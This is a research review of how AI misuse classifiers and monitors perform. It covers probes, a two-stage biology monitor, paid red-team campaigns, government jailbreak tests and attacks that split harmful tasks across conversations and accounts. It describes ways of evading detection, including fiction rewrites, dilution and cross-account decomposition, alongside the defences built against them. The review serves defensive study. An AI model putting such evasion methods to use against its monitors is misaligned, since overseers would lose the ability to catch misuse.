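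These rates are approximate. Every false positive rate the paper gives for lookalike conversations is a multiple of 1/61, so that set probably contained 61 conversations, and one more mistake would raise a rate by 1.6 percentage points.

The long attack prompts dilute a harmful request with whole libraries of innocent code. Prompts in the long benign set averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The basic probe missed nearly all of these attacks because averaging over that much text loses the signal. A probe that uses only the highest-scoring tokens keeps the signal, but a long innocent prompt gives it many more chances to find a suspicious token. One such design caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the long benign prompts.

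The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. This solved most of the problem without long training examples. Training another probe directly on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

Kramár and colleagues combined all the test sets into one weighted error, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts 10 times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a lookalike. These weights suit a service where attacks are rare, but they make the overall score a poor measure of how well a classifier detects disguised misuse. Flash's weighted error was only 2.04%, though it missed a fifth of the attacks rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues also claim that one of their probes outperformed all the language models, but in their main results that probe's error was 2.50%, higher than the errors of both Flash and the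 larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

When the probe decided the clear cases and passed the rest, about 8%, to Flash, the combination had a lower error than either method alone. The paper reports that a combination costing roughly a fiftieth as much as running Flash on everything still had a lower error than Flash alone. However, the uncertainty ranges for most of these comparisons overlap.

### OpenAI's biology monitor

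OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent (2025), a product that carries out tasks on the web, reports recall and precision for a two-stage biological misuse monitor. The first stage checks only whether material concerns biology. The second, a reasoning model, determines whether biology content could help someone build a weapon, either directly or as high-risk dual-use knowledge.

| Stage | Test material | Recall | Precision |
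|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | A sample resembling real traffic | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Deliberately difficult cases | 83.8% | 64.7% |

False positives in the first stage matter little because they only send harmless material to a second check. OpenAI set its first-stage threshold to catch at least 95% of biology content. Its first stage detects a topic, whereas Anthropic's detects harm. Lying about the purpose of a request works less well against a topic classifier, because a request about growing a virus is still about biology whatever reason the user gives. But a topic classifier leaves the hard decision of whether the request is harmful entirely to the second stage.

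The second stage missed about one harmful case in six. OpenAI tested it on jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version and on borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk biology, with labels from biology experts. Its recall on ordinary traffic may well be higher, since most harmful requests are probably more obvious than these. But these cases better indicate how it would perform against skilled attackers, who have reason to keep their requests borderline.

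The 64.7% precision doesn't apply to live traffic. At the same recall, it corresponds to a false positive rate of about 46% if half the test cases were harmful, but only about 5% if a tenth were. Even with a 5% false positive rate, precision would be about 0.2% if one biology exchange in 10,000 were harmful.

OpenAI has since added activation classifiers to this design. According to the GPT-5.6 system card, they monitor the model in sensitive areas while it runs. The card also reports that the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. A lower threshold also increases the number of blocks, including blocks of honest users, so this figure can't be read as a tenfold rise in recall. OpenAI acknowledges that its measures can inconvenience them.

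OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's monitors now use more context to catch cyber abuse by users it considers high-risk. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures measure refusals by the models themselves. The post gives no recall or precision for the classifiers around Astra, so its results can't be compared with the 2025 scores.

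### General models and specialised filters

*The bitter lesson of misuse detection* introduced BELLS, a benchmark for commercial products that filter a language model's traffic. These specialised filters did worse than general-purpose models asked to classify each prompt. This suggests that recognising harm takes broad knowledge, which a small filter trained on typical abuse may lack.

One objection to BELLS is that its benign prompts were too easy. If the benign prompts are about cooking and travel, a model can do well by flagging anything that sounds dangerous, and the test can't show how often it would flag a toxicologist's legitimate questions. The choice of benign prompts can make a large difference. In the Google results, Flash looks excellent on ordinary coding but much worse on security lookalikes. However, easy benign prompts don't explain why the specialised filters missed openly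 harmful requests, so the objection doesn't affect that half of the finding.

Specialised classifiers can still beat general models, despite the BELLS results. In the 2025 tests by Sharma and colleagues, classifiers fine-tuned from the small Claude 3.5 Haiku resisted more jailbreaks than the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompted to act as a classifier, even when the prompt included 32 worked examples. The smaller classifiers also refused fewer ordinary requests. They had the advantage of being trained on the same definition of harm that the test used, but a company could give its own classifier that advantage too. A capable model trained to detect one narrow danger should therefore not be equated with a low-cost filter meant for every kind of abuse.

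### The same task with a different apparent purpose

In most test sets, the harmful and benign prompts differ in subject as well as intent. If the harmful prompts are about explosives and the benign ones are about gardening, a detector can score well by recognising the subject. To measure how disguise affects detection, researchers need to keep the requested task the same and change only how it is presented.

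Kramár and colleagues did this for harmful examples. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each short attack as a natural part of a story, then confirmed with another automated check that the answers were still harmful. The selected probe missed 8.6% of the originals and 42.5% of the rewritten versions. For Flash, the miss rate rose from 8.6% to 20.7%.

With known jailbreaks applied to the same short attacks, Flash did about as well as before, and the selected probe missed only 2.4%, fewer than it missed when the attacks had no disguise. Many jailbreaks look strange, which can make a request easier to detect. Making the attacks look natural by presenting them as fiction reduced detection much more, but fiction is only one kind of natural disguise, and a false research purpose might work better or worse.

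Their lookalike conversations come closer to testing intent. They imitate attacks that begin innocently and become malicious over several messages, but stay benign throughout. The benign and malicious conversations aren't matched pairs that differ only in their endings, though, so differences in subject may still affect the scores.

A fully paired set would include every task twice, once with an innocent stated purpose and once with a harmful one. Suppose a detector flags 90% of the harmful versions and 20% of the innocent ones. An attacker who knows this will send the innocent version, which reduces recall to 20% even though the detector may appear to recognise intent well. A second detector that flags 85% of both versions would catch 85% of attackers who lie about their purpose, but it would also stop 85% of honest researchers. The gap between a detector's flag rates on the two versions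 measures how much it relies on attackers to reveal their purpose.

### New attacks and very low error rates

Researchers can test a classifier on attacks kept out of its training data, as Sharma and colleagues did, but these tests only include attacks that someone has already thought of. Anthropic's 2025 classifier design stopped more than 95% of held-out attempts, and further testing then found the two kinds of attack that led to exchange classifiers. The original score was accurate for its test set, but that set included too few of the attacks that people would try next.

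Adding each newly discovered attack to the test set, as OpenAI did with its monitor's past failures, helps prevent old weaknesses from returning. It also makes scores from different years hard to compare. A classifier may score lower because the test became harder, or higher because its developers trained it on attacks now in the test.

Fixed test sets are also too small to measure the low false positive rates needed to detect rare misuse. Sharma and colleagues used 5,000 ordinary conversations to measure extra refusals. Even if a detector flagged none of them, the rule of three would show only that its false positive rate was below 0.06%, with 95% confidence.

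A company can run millions of real conversations through a classifier but can't label them all by hand. Benign examples near the boundary are even harder to collect, because only a specialist can recognise them and specialists may disagree. If the classifier flags none of 300 benign virology questions, the company could claim a false positive rate below 1% for virologists, but that would still allow up to 1,000 false flags per 100,000 questions.

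## What happens when paid attackers adapt to the classifier

Real attackers try something else when a system refuses a request, and a fixed set of test attacks can't capture this. AI companies therefore also pay outsiders to attack their systems, and governments and nonprofit groups run similar tests. Skilled testers still get past most systems, though the best-defended ones now take them hours or days.

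### How a red-team bounty works

Anthropic has published the most detail about its campaigns with paid attackers. It gives participants access to a guarded model and a list of harmful questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It pays the most for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets answers to most or all of the questions.

Getting past the classifier isn't enough, because the answer may be vague or wrong. Sharma and colleagues therefore had a model without safety training answer the same questions, and used its answers to write a checklist of key facts for each question. A language model scored the answers participants obtained against the checklist. An answer earned money if it scored at least half the average for the model without safety training, so if that model averaged 12 points on a question, a participant needed 6.

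Paid attackers test a classifier more strictly than a fixed set of prompts does, because they can see what fails and change it. They also attack the whole product, including the software around the classifier. In the 2025 campaign, Anthropic described the system's design to participants, told them which of their answers had passed and usually let them resubmit once. A real attacker without scientific training would have no such help in judging which answers were good. Participants could also fail thousands of times without losing their accounts, which a real attacker could not count on.

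### The 2025 campaign

Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people, including academics, experienced red teamers and newcomers. About 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 requests and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Sharma and colleagues estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, but claimed only "over 3,000" hours. They calibrated the estimate with participants' self-reported hours, which may be too high. Anthropic paid up to $15,000 for a submission and $95,000 in all, or about $20 per estimated hour.

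None of the 113 submissions answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of the unguarded model, though nine answered at least seven. No submission matched the unguarded model's detail on more than five questions, and the most successful participant matched it on only six across all their submissions.

How much protection this offers depends on the attacker. Sharma and colleagues used a simple model of a long scientific project, in which the attacker gets a detailed answer for 60% of the steps and a partial one for the rest. If a project had ten independent steps that each needed a detailed answer, the attacker would get all ten only 0.6% of the time. An expert who could fill the gaps without help would do much better. The questions also varied widely in difficulty. At half detail, the hardest was answered in only four submissions and the easiest in more than 30.

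One submission at first appeared to be a universal jailbreak. Anthropic found that the output classifier had flagged the harmful text, but an error in the surrounding software let participants receive up to 128 more tokens, roughly 100 words, after the flag. In a fixed test of the classifier alone, those flags would have counted as successes. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also report that infrastructure bugs created effective jailbreaks during their later work.

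The main weakness of the 2025 result is that the classifiers refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is too high a rate for any popular product. Even an attacker who sent exactly what ordinary users send would have been refused nearly half the time. Sharma and colleagues later built a version that refused about 1.74% of traffic and stopped more attacks in a sample of the recorded ones, but the participants never had a chance to adapt to that version.

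### Four designs compared

In 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared four designs, each of which had been through its own red-team campaign. They used eight questions and defined a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets answers to at least six of them, with half the detail an unguarded model would give. Some of the nine best submissions from 2025 might have met that standard, though none was a universal jailbreak under the rules of the time.

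Because some campaigns were much larger than others, the researchers divided the number of vulnerabilities by the number of attempts. The table's last column adds a 95% interval for each rate, calculated as if attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 |
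| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 to 32 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 3 to 21 |
| Production system with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 |

The production system had the lowest rate, after an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, but the intervals overlap too much to show which of the three newer designs is best. Even if the exchange classifier were no better than the older pair, it would do this well by luck about one time in four. The evidence of improvement is stronger for the newer designs taken together, which had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts. If they were no better than the older pair, they would do this well about one time in 22.

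The campaigns also differed in ways that could affect the rates. The classifiers guarded three different Claude models. For the last two designs, Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions and showed participants sample questions with their checklists. These changes should have helped the attackers, which makes the low rates more impressive. But Anthropic also stopped charging attempts against a limited credit. If participants then made more attempts with less care, the rate per attempt would fall even if the classifier was no harder to beat.

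The same systems compare differently when measured by the time needed to find an attack. Four attacks on the older pair drew answers to all eight questions at half detail, and their discoverers reported spending an average of 27 hours. One attack on the exchange classifier achieved the same result after 100 hours. Bounty participants found no such attack on the cascade or the production system. The single high-risk vulnerability in the production system took 30 hours to find, less than a working week for one person.

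According to a footnote in the 2026 paper, expert red teamers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. An unsuccessful bounty campaign therefore shows only that its participants couldn't find a universal jailbreak in the time they chose to spend, and better attackers may still succeed.

### Tests by governments and independent groups

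Experts at the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for every system they tested, including some guarded by several layers of defence (*Frontier AI Trends Report*, 2025). They got past one leading system's safeguards against biological misuse in 10 minutes, using an attack that was already public. Another system, released six months later, took them more than seven hours and required a new attack. The institute expects a novice would take far longer.

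In a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, the institute's Xander Davies (2025) said that one model took about five hours to break on biological misuse but about 10 minutes on other kinds of harm. The latest models from different companies took from 30 minutes to five hours. He credited the improvement to companies' investment in safeguards, because more capable models were only slightly harder to break.

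Davies called the number of hours a "pretty rough metric". He also said the institute's attackers had developed more sophisticated methods each time the defences improved. Seven hours of work by a practised team in 2025 may therefore be a stronger attack than seven hours a year earlier.

Results for cyberattacks in 2026 are less reassuring. The Decoder reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, including multi-step agent tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the final version worked.

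OpenAI acknowledges that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks for the later GPT-5.6 Sol in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each one before release, but the institute expects further testing to find similar attacks. The institute's experts could read the safety monitor's reasoning and see its decisions as they worked, so a criminal without that access would probably need longer.

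On a fixed set of difficult cases, the same monitoring system had 94.8% recall for biology and 80.6% for cyber. Those averages no longer apply once testers have a method that works across many requests.

The AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI tested four models under the same conditions and estimated how much money an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak for each (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). It defined a universal jailbreak as one that works on more than three quarters of harmful requests in a domain. According to the press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), its software combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random attacks on each model, and experts guided the construction of another 500.

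| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | More than $14,200 |

If one company stops an attacker, the attacker can go to another, so the capable model with the weakest safeguards limits how much protection the best-guarded one provides. Expert guidance made the search for jailbreaks far more productive, as the random attacks made up two thirds of the total but found only 63 of the jailbreaks for Grok and 18 of those for Gemini.

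The zero for GPT-5.6 Sol differs from the government's results, likely in part because FAR.AI recombined known techniques, while the UK institute's experts had inside information and could invent attacks aimed at that system. Before releasing the model, OpenAI had also worked to fix the weaknesses the institute had found. FAR.AI calls its leaderboard a floor and says it tested only a representative set of attacks.

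There is no way to convert vulnerabilities per million attempts into expert hours or dollars. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, has begun to address this problem in cybersecurity. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the group has released the first version of a common method for rating how serious a jailbreak is.

### How much capability attackers lose

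A successful attack may still make the model less accurate. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measured this effect for two attacks that scattered a request through other text and made the model disguise its answer. Without an attack, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test. Its accuracy fell to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other.

The loss in accuracy is larger than it looks, because each question has four possible answers and guessing would score 25%. Measured from that baseline, the model kept about 15% of its advantage over guessing under one attack and about half under the other. A novice who couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones would get little reliable help from the model under either attack. The researchers were less reassured, because the large difference between the attacks suggested that somebody could find one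 that reduced accuracy less.

The 2025 campaign contains another sign that evading the classifiers can make attacks less effective. Sharma and colleagues replayed a random tenth of the participants' requests to several versions of the system. Even the model without safety training gave a sufficiently detailed harmful answer to only about 16% of them. They think this was because participants had changed the meaning of their questions to avoid the classifiers. Safety training reduced the figure to 14%, adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%.

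A jailbreak can also leave a model's abilities almost intact. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks and tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. The UK institute's cyber jailbreaks appeared to preserve the model's abilities on public tests too.

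These attacks may have weakened the model less because an agent must produce commands that work, so any attack that garbled them would have failed the test. OpenAI also chose its best attack from a very large search. With blocking turned on, an agent using that attack solved only 10.0% of the tasks at first, and none after OpenAI improved the safeguards. The protection came from detecting the attack, since the jailbreak barely weakened the model. A company therefore can't assume that an attacker who gets past its classifiers will have a badly weakened model.

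### What the campaigns say about disguise

Most attacks in these campaigns hide the meaning of the text or manipulate the model. Participants in 2025 used codes, role-play and gradual escalation, and some split harmful tasks into parts that looked innocent. The campaigns, like the fixed tests on held-out jailbreaks, are therefore weak evidence of whether the classifier would catch an attacker who asks the same question as a vaccine researcher in the same words.

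The best 2025 submissions come closer to that kind of disguise. Many either reworded a harmful question so that it looked innocent or drew out a very long answer that scored points through its length. Sharma and colleagues argue that both strategies mainly exploited the grader and that many of the high-scoring answers were much less useful than the unguarded model's.

That explanation is convincing for the long answers but less so for the reworded questions. If an innocent-looking question gets half the facts in a forbidden answer, the classifier may have missed the kind of request a careful imitator would send. We can't tell from the grader's scores because, as the researchers acknowledge, the grader had trouble distinguishing harmless knowledge from information that would help an attacker. It is also worrying that rewording worked at all against classifiers strict enough to refuse 44% of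 ordinary traffic.

Bounty rules discourage participants from exploring this further. Anthropic's 2026 rules increased the reward for universal attacks and reduced it for attacks that got answers to fewer questions. This makes sense if the main danger is a novice who needs help with every step. But an attack that reliably got the one answer an expert lacked would not count as a high-risk vulnerability. Participants would also earn nothing for getting full answers to legitimate questions that a malicious expert could use.

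Anthropic even counted participants on the assumption that attackers get caught. In 2025, it counted people as active only if the classifiers had blocked them at least three times. In 2026, it counted attempts only from users whose refusal rate was above 5%, to exclude people who were using the free access for something else. Both rules are reasonable for a jailbreak contest, but they would also exclude a participant who imitated honest users so well that the classifiers almost never blocked them.

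The rates per attempt don't measure recall either. Finding one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts doesn't mean the production system detected every other attempt. Some attempts would have failed without any classifier, many were probably slight variations on one another, and others may have obtained harmful answers to one or two questions.

Participants attacking the production system made about 114 attempts an hour. At that pace, the person who took 30 hours to find the vulnerability would have made about 3,400 attempts, and with a refusal rate above 5%, the system would have refused at least 170 of them. On a live service, the company would have many chances to ban the account before the search succeeded, unless the attacker spread the attempts over many accounts or practised elsewhere. Somebody posing as a vaccine researcher can take suitable wording from published papers, and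 so may never leave a similar record of attempts and refusals.

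## Experiments on harmful work split across conversations and accounts

Bounty contests pay people for getting forbidden answers, so they reveal little about attackers who never ask for one. Several research groups have studied such attackers more directly by splitting harmful tasks into parts that look benign, mixing the parts with honest requests and measuring how often a detector found them.

### Fifty questions that a weak model can't answer

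An attacker can already run a weak, openly available model with its safety training removed. A guarded commercial model therefore helps the attacker only with tasks that the weak model fails. In their 2025 study, Brown and colleagues defined uplift as the difference between two success rates on the same set of tasks, T:

uplift(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

Here r_attack is the share of tasks the attacker completes with the strong model's help, and r_weak is the share the weak model completes alone. If the weak model completes 90% of the tasks alone, uplift can't exceed 10 percentage points.

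Many existing tests were too easy to measure uplift. Most models, including weak ones, scored above 80% on the chemical, biological and cybercrime parts of HarmBench, a popular jailbreak test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, the published quiz on hazardous topics, without refusing. Questions that a model will answer anyway can't show how well disguising a request works.

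The researchers therefore had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions to be more dangerous and difficult, then applied three filters. They kept a question if three strong models willing to answer it agreed on the answer, if Claude refused it, and if two weak models got it wrong in at least four of five runs. Of 4,800 candidates, 4,042 passed the first filter and 1,227 the second. Only 50 biology questions, about 1% of the candidates, passed all three. The paper's appendix describes three rounds of generation totaling 7,500 candidates, which would make the share about 0.7%. The same process produced 15 cybersecurity questions.

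The answer key was based on agreement between models instead of an expert's judgment, so some of the "correct" answers may be wrong. Still, the questions seem to measure real knowledge. Across ten models, scores on them had a rank correlation of 0.94 with general ability in biology, compared with 0.11 for WMDP.

### How much the attacker gained

In the attack, a weak model divided each question into parts, sent them to a strong model and combined the answers. The table compares this attack with the best of four jailbreak methods, all limited to 12 calls to the strong model per question.

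| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Split into parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |

A refusal counts as a wrong answer, so some direct scores are far below the 25% expected from guessing. The weak model scored about 30% when it did all the steps alone, so GPT-5's help added about 20 points. Splitting had its largest advantage over jailbreaks on GPT-5, the model that resisted jailbreaks best. Better protection against jailbreaks may therefore push attackers towards splitting.

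The uplift depends heavily on how capable the attacker's own model is. Brown and colleagues replaced the weak model in the table, the small Qwen2.5-7B, with the much larger Qwen3-235B. The larger model answered 73% of the questions alone, and help from GPT-5 did not change that score. Help from Gemini 2.5 raised it to 85%. As open models improve, the uplift measured on these questions will shrink.

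The parts also looked less innocent than the idea of decomposition suggests, as GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of them. An account that is refused half the time would stand out, but the detectors in this study saw only the requests. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) split 600 harmful goals into five questions each, and GPT-5.2 refused 1.8% of those questions outright and 19.2% in part. How benign a part looks therefore varies greatly with the goal and with the model that does the splitting.

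Liao and colleagues also found that larger models within the same family could give answers that were more useful once combined. Partial refusals often still contained enough information to be useful. The experiment used language models to rate usefulness, and the ratings from some pairs of models agreed poorly.

### Detecting one part at a time

Brown and colleagues took the safe requests in their detection tests from WMDP questions, so those requests all concerned hazardous subjects. This makes attackers harder to detect than they would be among people asking for homework help.

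The researchers retrained Llama Guard 3 on a fifth of the safe and unsafe prompts to give it examples of the attack it would face. This raised its AUC from 0.60 to 0.76 on split requests and from 0.71 to 0.89 on jailbreaks. If scores follow the bell curves assumed earlier, a detector that flags 0.1% of benign requests would catch about 2% of the split requests and 9% of the jailbreaks, compared with the 5% catch rate assumed in Redwood Research's plan for monitoring and bans.

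High recall came with many false positives. When one request in 100 was harmful and the filter caught 90% of the harmful ones, only 1.5% of the requests it flagged were harmful. By Bayes' rule, this means it flagged about 60% of the benign requests.

### Remembering a user's most suspicious requests

A company that can link a user's requests could have a model read the latest ones together. Brown and colleagues assumed that the model could read about 30 at a time. If one request in 100 is harmful, the latest 30 include a harmful one only 26% of the time, so a user can easily defeat this defence by mixing harmful requests with many benign ones.

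Their alternative is a buffer that holds the 30 most suspicious requests from the user's whole history, based on the score the retrained Llama Guard gives each request. A second model reads them in order of suspicion and labels the user harmful or benign. If the label is harmful, the system denies the user's later requests.

The researchers tested the buffer on simulated users with 10 to 400 requests each. When the retrained Llama Guard read the buffer, the AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.79. With Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model, it rose from 0.71 to 0.86. The larger model was worse than Llama Guard at judging single requests but much better at recognising a pattern across them.

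Even an AUC of 0.86 is modest for detecting rare misuse. Under the bell-curve assumption, a company willing to flag one honest user in 1,000 would catch about 6% of attackers. This 6% already takes each user's whole history into account, whereas Redwood's 5% was the chance of catching each request, so the chance of catching an attacker at least once would grow over a long campaign.

Dilution weakens the buffer because benign requests that look suspicious can take the place of harmful ones. Suppose a user sends 400 requests and four are harmful. If the scores follow bell curves with an AUC of 0.76, about a third of the harmful requests will rank in the top 30. The second model would then typically receive one harmful request and 29 benign ones. Brown and colleagues report that dilution could still significantly increase false positives for every classifier they tried.

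The results in their appendix are more favourable to the buffer. With recall fixed at 90%, the precision of the single-request filter fell from 15.6% when one request in ten was harmful to 0.3% when one in 1,000 was. The buffer's precision stayed between 13% and 19%, even at one in 4,000. But the filter's precision would fall more even if the two were equally good, because the filter judges requests while the buffer judges users, and adding benign requests makes harmful requests rarer without making harmful users rarer.

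The result at one in 4,000 is also hard to interpret. At that rate, there is only about a 10% chance that a harmful user with 400 requests, the longest history in the main experiment, sent any harmful request. If the appendix used histories of similar length, the buffer's precision at that rate mostly reflects how many harmful users the researchers put in the test.

### Agents that carry out the plan in one conversation

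A monitor has more evidence when the model is an agent, because it can see the agent's actions as well as the user's requests. Chen, Joshi and colleagues studied this case in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025). A sequential monitor rereads the conversation after each new message and estimates whether the requests add up to a harmful goal. Their test set, DecomposedHarm, contains harmful agent tasks that a model split into parts and people then checked. They found that inserting random benign tasks made the harmful goal harder to recognise.

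Pramod and colleagues used 582 harmful and 583 benign tasks from that set in their October 2026 benchmark. Each harmful task had three to thirteen parts. A Gemma model wrote the agent's replies and simulated its tool results, turning each list of requests into a full conversation. The table shows the results for five monitors, all running on the same Gemma model. The last column is the share of harmful conversations in which the first flag came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of its goal.

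| What the monitor judged | AUC | Recall at a 10% false positive rate | First flag in time window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message alone | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The user's goal, from the whole conversation | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The agent's latest action, given the whole conversation | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Suspicious passages that another step had extracted | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% |
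| Chen and colleagues' method, with step-by-step reasoning | 0.958 | 94.9% | 26.1% |

These AUCs are far higher than those for split biology questions, even though the first monitor saw only one message at a time. Splitting the task probably hid much less here because the agent itself eventually had to do something openly harmful, such as sending a phishing email, whereas someone who only asks questions can do the harmful part elsewhere.

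Reading the whole conversation took little extra effort and raised recall by about 15 to 17 points. But with a 10% false positive rate and one harmful conversation in 10,000, fewer than one flag in 1,000 would be correct.

Most flags outside the time window came too early. Pramod and colleagues read 21 of them and found that many concerned preparatory steps that did no direct harm. In one case, the conversation had contained nothing harmful up to that point. The researchers treat early flags as failures because they interrupt the agent before there is good reason to. An early flag on a real attacker is still useful to a company that sends flags to reviewers, so the last column understates the monitors' value for that purpose. The column may also overstate the monitors' accuracy, because the researchers chose thresholds on the test data. When they fixed the thresholds in advance, Gemma's scores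 in that column fell by about 12 points on average.

The benchmark also includes 1,644 altered conversations in which the agent refuses at some point. When the agent refused at its first harmful step, most monitors that judged actions flagged between 28% and 48% of the conversations. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives because the agent did nothing harmful. If a company counts users rather than conversations, many of these flags are correct detections, because the user did ask for help with a harmful task.

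Monitors that judged the user's goal failed on another threat, in which someone other than the user plants instructions in material the agent reads. Because the user is innocent in these cases, the monitors' AUC fell to about 0.52, while monitors that judged the agent's actions reached 0.985.

### Connecting requests by their content

An attacker can defeat a per-user buffer by changing accounts. Brown and colleagues acknowledged this in 2025 but pointed out that new accounts cost money and take effort to set up, and that switching between them can look abnormal. In follow-up work in 2026, they tried to detect an attack across accounts without knowing who owned each one.

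The 2026 attack by Brown and colleagues divided hacking exercises among agents in separate accounts. It solved 36.7% to 40% of a difficult set, while the coordinating model alone solved none. A standard monitor that read one agent's work at a time caught only about 20% of these attacks at modest false positive rates. It caught essentially all of the attacks that one agent carried out in a single context.

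The new monitor looks for similar work across accounts. It starts with the standard monitor's suspicion score. Another model then converts the conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. The system compares this embedding with the average embedding of each existing cluster of conversations. The conversation joins the closest cluster if the two are similar enough, and otherwise starts a new one. Comparing a conversation with a few cluster averages is much faster than comparing it with every earlier conversation.

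The system keeps the most suspicious conversations in each cluster. If several of them have moderately high scores that add up to more than a threshold, a language model reads them together with the new request and decides whether to refuse it. The model also does this if the new request is suspicious on its own. About 99% of traffic never reaches this slow step, so most users notice no delay.

Brown and colleagues mixed attacks with 10 or 100 times as many benign conversations. The new monitor had a better combination of precision and recall than the standard one and caught attacks after the attacker had completed about 30% fewer steps. Its advantage shrank as benign traffic grew. Even at 100 to 1, attacks were about 100,000 times as common as in the earlier example of one in ten million, so the experiment can't show whether any advantage would remain at the lower rate.

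A team with full knowledge of the monitor also attacked it for two months, and the researchers used the results to improve it. The monitor unexpectedly caught ordinary jailbreaks too, because attackers reused variants of the same jailbreak in different accounts. Spreading the search for a jailbreak over many accounts may therefore be less safe for attackers than it seems.

Similarity is a weaker clue when the parts of a task concern different subjects. Liao and colleagues give the example of someone who plans to sell fake concert tickets and asks separately about ticket security features, home printing, photographs for online listings and resale sites. An ordinary embedding places these questions far apart, so the researchers trained a small model to place requests that serve the same goal closer together. When a new request arrives, the system retrieves the closest earlier ones and a second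 model judges them as a group.

On reworded test requests, the small model's ten closest matches contained 65% of the other parts of the same task, compared with 59% for a general embedding model with more than 25 times as many parameters. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, retrieving five earlier requests instead of one raised recall from 52% to 74%. Precision stayed at about 91% on the test set's mix of harmful and benign tasks.

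Better retrieval would add little to that recall. When the researchers gave the judge five requests known to belong to the same task, recall ranged from 62% to 78% across judge models. Qwen3-14B had the highest precision but the lowest recall. These tests also let the system retrieve all the other parts of the task, whereas a live monitor would have only the parts the attacker had already sent, and none for the first request.

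Liao and colleagues then hid the parts among 50,000 requests from WildChat. Their model's closest match still belonged to the same task 96% of the time, but this fell to 77% after they added five similar-looking requests from other tasks for each part. With these lookalikes and further competing tasks, all the embedding models they tested matched 88% to 96% of the parts of benign tasks correctly, but only 51% to 62% of the parts of harmful ones. A few close lookalikes reduced accuracy much more than a large volume of unrelated traffic did. If many virologists used a service, their requests would provide such lookalikes without any effort from the attacker.

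### When nothing connects the accounts

Sun and colleagues worked out how well an ideal defender could do when an attacker's accounts share no payment details, timing or other traces, and honest users also ask for each part of the harmful task. This defender sees every request and knows exactly what answering it would help someone do, but doesn't know which answers reach the same person.

To stop a task, the defender needs to block only one of its parts. Suppose a task has three parts, which honest users request 10, 20 and 30 times. The cheapest way to stop the attacker is to block the first part for everyone, at a cost of 10 honest requests. Blocking it half the time costs five honest requests on average and stops the attacker half the time. If D is the sum of these cheapest costs over all the tasks and B is the number of honest requests the defender can afford to block, the lowest possible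 success rate for the attacker's best task is

success rate = max(0, 1 − B/D)

This is the total variation limit again, with a distance of zero between the attacker's request and the honest ones.

The researchers tested this with 91 programming tasks for cyberattacks. The tasks had 365 parts in all, and 11,393 benign requests were for the same parts. Stopping every attack would mean blocking 1,998 of the benign requests (D), or 17.5%. If the defender could block only 1% of them, attackers would succeed about 94% of the time, according to the formula.

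The defender does much better if honest users keep the same accounts. It can then trust familiar accounts and block a sensitive part when a new account asks for it. In the most favourable arrangement, this stopped every attack while blocking only 0.8% of the matching benign requests. Each further attempt by the attacker erodes the advantage. If β is the share of benign requests blocked, d is the share that would have to be blocked to stop every single-attempt attack and R is the number of attempts allowed for each part, then for small β

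success rate ≈ 1 − β/(dR)

With β at 1% and d at 0.8%, attackers succeed 37% of the time with two attempts and 92% of the time with sixteen. The exact formula also includes the extra requests honest users make when they retry.

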